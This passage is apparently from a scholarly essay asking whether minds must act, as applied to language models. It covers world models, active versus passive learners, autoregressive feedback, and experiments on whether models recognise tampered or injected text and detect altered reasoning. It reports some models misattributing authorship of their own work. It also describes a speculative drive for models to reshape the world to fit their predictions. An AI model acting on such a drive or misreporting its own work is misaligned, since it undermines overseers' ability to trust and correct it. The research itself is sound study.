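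The abilities are narrow, though. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger ones, which suggests that the system is reliable only in situations similar to that data. For picking and placing, they also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so a person had done part of the planning. The success rates are imprecise because they are averages over ten trials. Eight successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%.

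### Separating causes that look alike

A record of actions can supply information that video alone may lack. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, study when accurate prediction means that systems of the same general type as V-JEPA 2 have found the hidden causes of their input. In general, accurate prediction is not enough to show this.

Suppose the temperatures of rooms A and B drift back towards 20 degrees at the same rate, with independent random scatter from the same bell-shaped distribution. A system could describe them by the temperature of each room, or by their average and half their difference. The average and half-difference also drift at the same rate as each other and have independent scatter, so the second description predicts the future exactly as well as the first. A system that only observes the temperatures therefore has no basis for preferring the description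 in terms of individual rooms.

Now someone lights a stove in room A, warming it by 4 degrees. In the description by rooms, one number changes. In the other description, the average and half the difference both rise by 2. A stove that warms room B by the same amount raises the average by 2 and lowers half the difference by 2. If the record includes the stoves, the description by rooms stands out because each stove changes only one of its numbers.

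Liu and colleagues prove a general version. With d hidden variables, their theorem requires 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the variables differ enough, so two rooms would require five. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, lighting stoves that only shift the temperature would not be enough. Some of the actions would have to change how much the temperature varies, as opening a window on a gusty day might. The theorem also assumes that the input loses no information about the hidden variables, and that the training objective stops the system from discarding any. The system then recovers each variable separately, though possibly in a different order and on a different scale. In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered the variables as predicted, and it still worked when the violations were moderate.

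The theorem does not require the learner to act, though the title suggests otherwise. It treats actions as inputs that the system observes, and the proof holds no matter who chose them. It gives a sufficient condition, so other kinds of variation might lead to the same result. The theorem therefore fits the earlier conclusion about the lamps.

### A carousel for programs

Researchers can give an active and a passive program the same experience, which they could never quite do with the two kittens in the carousel. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, compared active and passive learners on 31 simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run or moving an object to a target. They used reinforcement learning with a world model, in which a program learns to predict what its actions will lead to, then practises on those predictions to find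 out which actions earn reward.

An active agent collected its own data. A "tandem" agent received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random numbers its network started with. From the beginning of its training, a "passive" agent could draw on everything the active agent ever collected. Ostrovski and colleagues introduced the tandem design in 2021 for programs without a world model.

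The active agents usually did better. In one task a point has to travel through a maze from one corner to the opposite one, and only the active agent learned to do it. Chen and colleagues counted how many visits the training data contained to the places along each agent's final route. The median was 650 visits for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The passive and tandem agents had moved into places with little training data, and their predictions there were poor.

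For example, suppose a learner studies the log of a skilled caretaker who always kept the cold room between 18 and 21 degrees. Because the log never shows the heater at full power for long, the learner may wrongly predict that full power brings the room to exactly 20 degrees and holds it there. When it practises using only its own predictions, running the heater at full power looks like an excellent plan. An active learner would try the plan, find the room at 35 degrees, and correct its model, whereas a passive learner goes on improving a plan that depends on the mistake.

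The active agent collected data that happened to correct its own mistakes, but the tandem agent had started from different random numbers and made different mistakes. The choosers in Markant and Gureckis's experiment had a similar advantage over their partners.

The disadvantage also depended heavily on whose data the passive agent received.

| Data available to the passive agent | How well it did |
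|---|---|
| Everything another agent collected while learning the task | Usually worse than that agent |
| Only the later half of those data, when the other agent was most skilled | Worse still |
| Data from an agent rewarded for exploring | Generally better than the exploring agent, and sometimes as well as an agent that had practised the task |
| Another agent's data plus about 10% of its own | About as well as the active agent |

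Chen and colleagues let the passive agent collect its own data only after its predictions had become unusually poor. It needed an average of 5.67% self-collected data across the 31 tasks, and almost none in the game *Space Invaders* because it could already play. On hard tasks, a mixture of exploring and pursuing the task worked better than exploring alone, which collected too much irrelevant data.

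Other work suggests that the choice of training data matters even when the amount is fixed. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) found that, in a simple maze, a model trained on random movements simulated the effects of actions better than one trained on the same amount of data from near-expert players, who rarely do anything unusual. In a harder task of pushing an object, varied data also helped, but the best source depended on the test. *RECALL* (2026) found that extra demonstrations improved a robot controller more when they began where the controller was uncertain than when the same number began at the start of the task.

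The comparisons support a moderate version of the claim about learning. Interaction gives a learner data suited to its own errors, and even a small amount can help a lot. But broad data from someone else can provide much of the same benefit, so the experiments do not show that a passive learner is confined to shallow models. Chen and colleagues also measured how well the agents acted, which is not the same as how much they knew. When they gave the tandem agent a copy of the active agent's world model at every step, it still did worse on some tasks. On those tasks it had trouble working out what to do, as Prinz suspected of the riding kittens.

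All the agents in these comparisons, including the passive ones, saw which action went with which result, and Chen's agents also received rewards. A language model learning from text gets this information only where the writer happens to supply it. The experiments therefore compare acting with learning from a record that pairs actions with results, and they provide less evidence about a learner whose record omits the actions.

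### What success leaves open

Suppose engineers improved V-JEPA 2's successor until it could clear a table as well as a person. A defender of *Generating meaning* could still deny that its internal states meant anything to it. That denial would be hard to maintain if a state means a cup because it reliably correlates with cups and guides behaviour towards them, since the robot's states already do this to some degree. But if meaning depends on the learner's own history of acting, as the comparison with banknotes suggested, the robot's states lack meaning because of how people trained it, however well it clears the table. Neither theory predicts that the robot will clear the table badly, so watching it cannot decide between them.

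The account of "fragile" is easier to test, because it is a claim about how people come to understand words. Evidence from people born without arms and from children who have never sat up counts against the idea that a person must have made the movements relevant to each concept in order to have it, but is compatible with the broader idea that concepts need some history of acting and sensing, since all these people had one.

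The robot arm acts, but the outcomes of its actions do not matter to it. It chooses movements, predicts their effects and corrects itself, which goes beyond many requirements for active inference. But its goal is a photograph that somebody else provides, and it would pursue a photograph of a broken cup in the same way. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained had rewards, but these were numbers that programmers had attached to outcomes. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues contrast such rewards with an organism's signals of success and failure, which arise from its own bodily dynamics. More practice would not remove this difference between the arm and an organism.

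## Whether a model's own outputs, fed back as inputs, count as action

A language model's predictions don't affect its next input while it learns from stored text, but they do when people use it to write. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one and adds it to the end of the text. The model then processes the longer text to calculate probabilities for the next token. This loop, called autoregressive feedback, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a set length.

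The program can pick tokens in several ways. A plain sampler picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.7 comes up seven times in ten. A greedy program always picks the most probable token. A setting called temperature covers the range between these two methods, and lowering it makes likely tokens even more likely.

Suppose the cold-room system without a heater wrote its forecast for the next hour into the temperature log, then read the log, including that forecast, before forecasting the hour after. Its earlier forecasts would affect its later ones but not the temperature of the room. If this counts as action, then a model that learned passively acts whenever someone uses it to generate text.

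### A small action with every token

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) come close to counting a model's outputs as action. They treat the outputs as active states, the states through which a system affects its surroundings, and call each token in a conversation "a micro-action". The tokens end up on web pages and in other software, users carry out plans that a model wrote for them, and readers change how they think. Some of these effects later show up in the text that developers use to train new models. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think that language models are passive to a degree, not absolutely, and that Pezzulo and colleagues overstate how much these models differ from organisms.

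They think language models lack a fast loop from acting to perceiving the result. An animal senses the effect of a movement almost at once, but developers train a new generation of a model only about once a year, and little information about what the old model did reaches the new one. They illustrate the value of a fast loop with a person whose only sensory input is a stream from dozens of security cameras. Waving a hand would be a good way for this person to find out which figure on the screens is them.

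They also point out that a model in use does not distinguish its own outputs from outside input, because both become part of the text it reads. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from external influences.

Their account makes action easy to come by, since even a pendulum that nudges its beam has active states.

### Four conditions

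A more demanding notion of action could have four conditions:

1. The output changes what the system later receives as input.
2. Something selected the output because it would have that effect.
3. The system distinguishes the effects of its outputs from outside events.
4. The effect passes through a world that the system does not control.

Someone reaching for a cup meets all four conditions. The reach changes what they see and feels, and they reached in order to hold the cup. They can tell their own movement from a push, and the cup may slip. The pendulum affects its own later motion through the beam, but nothing selected its swing for that purpose, and it does not distinguish its own influence from its neighbour's.

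A thermostat is harder to classify. Its heater changes later readings by warming a room, whose temperature an open window can also affect, and an engineer chose its rule for that effect. But it does not distinguish the warmth of its heater from the warmth of the sun. Many people would still say that it acts on the room, and people with delusion of control, who experience their own movements as controlled by something else, certainly act. Distinguishing one's own effects is therefore probably necessary for learning from action, or for recognizing an action as one's own, but not for acting. A system also doesn't need a direct signal of what it has done, since the "strange" things that Friston and colleagues describe infer their own actions from the effects.

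Requiring action to change the outside world excludes cases where a system makes prediction easier only by changing its own records. The system that writes in its own log could make its next forecast easy by entering "20 degrees", but the pipes would still freeze. Theorists who count shifts of attention as action will reject this condition, because attention need not change anything outside the system.

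### Picking a token for what follows

Suppose a model has to continue a text with token A or token B. The surprise figures below use natural logarithms.

| | Probability | Surprise of the token | Surprise of the text that follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 1.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.1 | 1.30 |

A system that acted to reduce its total surprise would pick B. It would accept an unlikely token to get a more predictable continuation, much as Vance's partygoers accept surprises now to have fewer later. A plain sampler picks B only 30% of the time, and a greedy program never does. Neither uses the column for the text that follows when choosing a token.

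Training on stored text discourages a model from favouring B for this reason. The 0.3 reflects how often B came next in the training data. If the model raised its probability for B to 0.9, the stored text would still continue with A seven times in ten, and the model's average surprise at this token would rise from 0.61 to 1.64. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue more generally in *From Simulation to Enaction* that such a model has no incentive to represent the consequences of its outputs, because its outputs have no consequences during this stage of training.

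Some programs compare whole continuations and keep the most probable one. Such a program would pick B in the example, so it selects a token partly for its effect on later text. But the selection happens outside the network, so whether "the model" selected B depends on whether the search program counts as part of the model.

Falling surprise is not evidence of selection either. Asvin G. and Lindsey had a base model, trained only to predict text, continue passages from the web. At low temperatures, its uncertainty about the next token fell as the passage went on. The program kept choosing likely tokens, and a run of likely tokens makes this model more confident about the next one. The program did not choose them to make the rest of the text predictable.

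A system that did select tokens to reduce its prediction error might not write anything worth reading, because text that repeats one phrase is very easy to predict. Such text is the written counterpart of the dark room.

Reinforcement learning rewards some answers over others, so it selects outputs for their effects. Suppose a model begins 70% of its answers with A and 30% with B, and that answers beginning with A are right 40% of the time and those beginning with B 80%. The model is right 52% of the time overall. Answers beginning with B do better than that average, so training raises the probability of B. The model still samples from its probabilities afterwards, but they now depend on what each token tends to lead to.

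One could object that training did the selecting and the model only carries out the result. But evolution likewise selected a newborn's response of breathing harder when its blood oxygen falls, and theorists who speak of autonomic action count that response as action. A stricter reading would require the system to compare alternatives at the time, as Kiverstein and colleagues require for "adaptive" active inference. In either case, training rewards the model for being right rather than for being unsurprised. The model may therefore act without doing active inference in Hohwy's sense, unless one redescribes the reward as an outcome that the model prefers, as some theorists would.

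### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A system that cannot tell its outputs from outside events can make a specific kind of error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert always knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert knew.

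The model gives each box a probability of one half until the expert opens one, and then correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about the prize, so it samples a box, say box 1. In the records, a prize always followed when someone opened box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, as if someone who knew where the prize was had chosen the box. But the choice was a guess, so the true probability is still one half.

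The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention. The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is because the prize's position caused it. A random choice has no such cause, so the probability should stay at one half until the box is open. Treating one's own random choice as evidence is the same mistake as turning on a light and concluding that somebody is at home. Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to the copy of a motor command that the brain is thought to send to its sensory areas. That copy may be why people cannot tickle themselves.

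A language model trained on diaries could mistake its own output for evidence about the world. The diarists had looked at a thermometer before they wrote "12 degrees this morning". The model has no thermometer, but after writing those words it may go on to describe frost on the windows, as a diarist would. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers even though the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. *Predictive Minds* suggests that marking which words are the model's and which are the user's could reduce this kind of error.

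Treating the model's choice as evidence does no harm if the text already shows where the prize is, because the choice adds no information. Ortega and colleagues also consider a version in which the choice comes first and determines where the prize goes, so certainty of a prize is correct. Autoregressive feedback is harmless in fiction for the same reason, since a character's coat is red once the writer has written that it is. It can mislead in a report, where the facts don't depend on what the model writes.

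### Whether models recognize their own text

Researchers have tested in several ways whether language models can recognize their own text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short passages, then showed all 1,000 to every model and asked whether it had written each one. Answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82%, and 72% on a second set of longer passages. When they had to choose the writer from a list of the ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Almost all their answers named a GPT or Claude model.

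*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a result that looks more favourable. One model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own text, and a probability near zero for human writing and famous passages. But it was similarly confident that it had written summaries produced by a base model. It seems to have recognized text that it could have written, not specifically text that it had written.

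Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for self-recognition in the probabilities a model assigns to tokens instead of in its answers. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model further trained as an assistant, read its own responses to 20 questions and four other models' responses to the same questions. It was more certain of each next token when reading its own responses. All five models showed this effect when tested the same way. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama, which lacks the assistant training, did not show it.

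They also compared versions of a single model, OLMo-3, saved at successive stages of training. The effect was absent in the base version and appeared after training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. It spread to other text after training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning widened it a little further. The example answers and preferences are stored data that the model's own outputs do not affect, so a model can acquire a form of self-recognition without a history of acting.

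This recognition may be shallow. The model internally estimates how surprising each incoming token is, and the tokens in its own text are rarely surprising. When Asvin G. and Lindsey artificially raised that estimate, the model's uncertainty about the next token rose too. Low surprise is some evidence that the model wrote a text, but familiar text from another source might be just as unsurprising.

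### Tampering with a model's output

A better test is to change a model's words while it is writing. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, did this to 19 open models as they answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model produced "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model read it back.

In every model, tokens after a swap were more surprising than tokens in undisturbed answers. The written replies varied much more between models, with 1% to 46% remarking that a word was out of place and 62% to 97% becoming incoherent or fixating on the odd word. Fewer than one in 1,000 mentioned a substitution. Some replies blamed a typo or the user, and others took responsibility. One model apologized for "rowboat" with "My mistake!" The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and three of them formed the jury that classified the replies.

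In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning that four open models produce before they answer. They warned the models that someone might have changed it, which was true half the time. The models detected changes only modestly better than chance, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, so they were probably responding to oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own writing. When told that there had been a change, they could often find an irrelevant inserted step (42.5% to 89.5% of the time), but hardly ever a paraphrased or missing one.

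More capable models do somewhat better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found which of two harmless options a model consistently preferred, such as indie games over blockbusters, then inserted text attributed to the model that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards whether any of the text was not its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never raised a false alarm. Under the most favourable instructions, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

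Whether a model recognised text as its own often did not match how it behaved. Opus 4.5 sometimes accepted the inserted text as its own but went back to its usual preference, and sometimes denied writing the text but followed it anyway. Detection also depended on superficial cues such as style. When simply asked to continue a conversation containing a replaced turn, nearly all models did so without comment.

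### Comparing a word with an intention

People who say the wrong word can often tell at once that they meant something else, without working out whether the word is typical of them. A few experiments suggest that language models can do something similar. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He forced the answer to be a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

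Lindsey then recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept of bread. He repeated the test, adding this pattern while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The model now accepted "bread" as intentional more often, and invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect. The model's verdict therefore depended partly on what it had been prepared to say before the word appeared.

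Asvin G. and Lindsey found the same kind of comparison in Llama. Asked to think of a food and describe it, the model settles on one before producing its first word. The researchers let it answer freely, then replaced part of its stored activity with activity from a request to describe haggis. The model reported that somebody had inserted the answer it had written itself. When the researchers did insert text and changed the stored intention to match, the model stopped reporting the insertion. The swaps worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report whether the answer was its own. This mechanism operates separately from the estimate of surprise.

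This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the copy of a motor command. In both cases, a record of what the system was about to do helps it judge whether it caused an event. But the brain, on the usual account, uses its copy continuously while a person moves, whereas the language model seems to use its record when asked.

### Detecting and controlling internal states

Lindsey also tested whether a model can detect interference with its internal activity before the interference shows up in its words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", and asked whether it could detect one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and identified its subject on about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

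| Study | Systems | Detected an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Not reported separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | Up to 53.9% | Up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 31.7% | Up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | A model for images and text | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

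The second study, Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that models often detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time. The same injections could also make Qwen agree to absurd suggestions. On 29% of trials at one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign that injections made it say yes to plain questions whose answer was no, but at some settings it seemed readier to say yes to questions framed like the test. At the settings they trusted most, it still reported injected thoughts more often than hands. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a smaller gap between detecting a concept and naming it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), eight open models reported on their own computation,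 and none did better than under a sham control.

Further training also seems to matter here. In a 2026 study of open models, Macar and colleagues found that the same ability is absent in base models and emerges during training on preferences. But this ability is only indirectly relevant to action, because detecting interference with one's internal states is different from distinguishing the effects of one's outputs from outside events, and a system could have either ability without the other.

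Controlling internal states bears more directly on the claim that a mind must at least be able to direct its attention. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how strongly the concept was present in their internal activity. In every model, the concept was stronger when he told the model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, though in most models it was above the normal level in both cases. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. Merely mentioning in the prompt that one does or doesn't often think about aquariums produced little or no difference, so the effect doesn't come only from reading the word. In Opus 4.1, the concept had faded by the last stage of processing and did not affect the copied sentence.

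Ji-An (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, used a method like neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by seeing a measure of it. The models received sentences with labels that reflected their own internal activity. They learned to report some of that activity, but could control only a small part of it.

By the definition used so far, Opus 4.1 performed a covert action, since it changed its own processing without changing its output. Anyone who thinks a motionless person acts by directing attention has little reason to deny this, unless they also require a conscious goal, as Metzinger does. These experiments cannot test whether Opus 4.1 had such a goal.

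### Sampling, reasoning, conversation and tools

The four conditions give different verdicts on different ways of using a model.

| | Changes later input | Selected for that effect | Distinguishes its effects from outside events | Effect passes through an outside world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a base model | Yes | No | No good evidence | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded the answers it led to | Slightly better than chance, after a warning | No |
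| A model trained by reinforcement, in conversation | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if a person replies |
| An agent with tools | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded results | Varies with the setting | Yes |

Sampling from a base model meets only one condition for action, that outputs change later inputs. It is like a forecaster writing a log and then reading it. If sampling counted as action, the claim that minds must act would rule out almost nothing.

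Written reasoning is closer to action. Someone who multiplies large numbers on paper writes down a digit in order to read it a moment later. A model whose developers rewarded correct answers will tend to write the intermediate steps that help it reach them. The model reads back exactly what it wrote, unless someone tampers with the text, so it is more like Pezzulo's traveller mentally going through the luggage than the traveller walking through the rooms. Anyone who counts a paralysed person's silent thought as action should probably count written reasoning too, but a definition of action that requires an outside world would exclude both.

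In a conversation, a model's question may lead a person to supply a fact that the model could not have produced. The person may also ignore the question, so the model does not control the result. If training rewarded questions that drew out useful answers, asking such a question meets the conditions about selection and the outside world, just as reaching for a cup does.

Agents with tools are language models whose outputs can include commands that another program carries out. Suppose such an agent reads that the cold room is at 16 degrees and writes a command to turn on the heater. An hour later the thermometer's new reading, 18, is added to its text. If someone had disconnected the heater, the reading would still be 16, and the agent could infer that the command had failed. This is the loop from acting to perceiving that *Predictive Minds* found missing in 2023, and it can be completed in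 seconds. But the experience usually doesn't change the model's connections, so what the agent learns about the heater lasts only as long as the text does.

Whether agents can tell their own actions apart from other events is less clear. The text usually contains labels separating the model's commands from their results, a cue that a base model lacks. But when Wang and colleagues gave models records of coding agents and asked whether the actions were the models' own, the answers depended heavily on the material. Claude Opus 4.5 performed well on coding records but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse. Some models were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of nearly everything, including most of its own successes.

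These tests measure whether a model can tell who wrote something. The example of the boxes suggests that an agent instead needs to avoid treating its own choices as evidence about what caused them. An agent might misremember whether it turned on the light and still reason correctly about a light it knows it turned on, or it might remember correctly and reason wrongly. In a more relevant test, an agent would turn on the light itself and then estimate how likely it is that somebody is at home.

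### Slower loops

Predictions can also change what they predict when nobody feeds them back directly, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, and drivers who expect a queue avoid the bridge, so the actual share is 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.8 leads to a share of 0.4. If the service then forecasts 0.4, the share is 0.6, and if it keeps copying the latest share, its forecasts settle at about 0.53, where they are accurate. The service's outputs have changed its input through drivers it does not control, but it only copied the latest share and would have done the same if drivers had ignored its forecasts. It would be selecting forecasts for their effects if it published a particular figure because drivers' reactions would make that figure accurate.

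Training on text that models wrote is a similar loop, and *Predictive Minds* describes three forms of it, from loosest to tightest. Developers may train on web data without filtering out model-written pages, train a model further on its conversations with users, or update it continuously as people respond. Kulveit and his co-authors add that successive models must be similar enough for one to identify with the next, because otherwise the model that acted and the model that perceives the result are different systems.

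The example of tokens A and B shows the effect the slowest form can have. If a model always writes the likelier token, A, and its output makes up a tenth of the next model's training text, A will appear there 73% of the time instead of 70%. The next model's average surprise at whether A or B comes next will be 0.58 instead of 0.61, because the text has moved towards the first model's predictions and become slightly easier to predict.

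Kulveit and his co-authors expect that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if no developer intended it. The drift from 70% to 73% is not yet evidence for this, because it came from greedy token selection, which did not choose A for its effect on the next model's training. Ordinary training scores each model on how well it predicts the text it receives and does not reward it for having made that text predictable. The drive they describe would require training that rewarded a model for the later effects of its outputs. Continuous updating could come to do this, depending on what signal the developers used.
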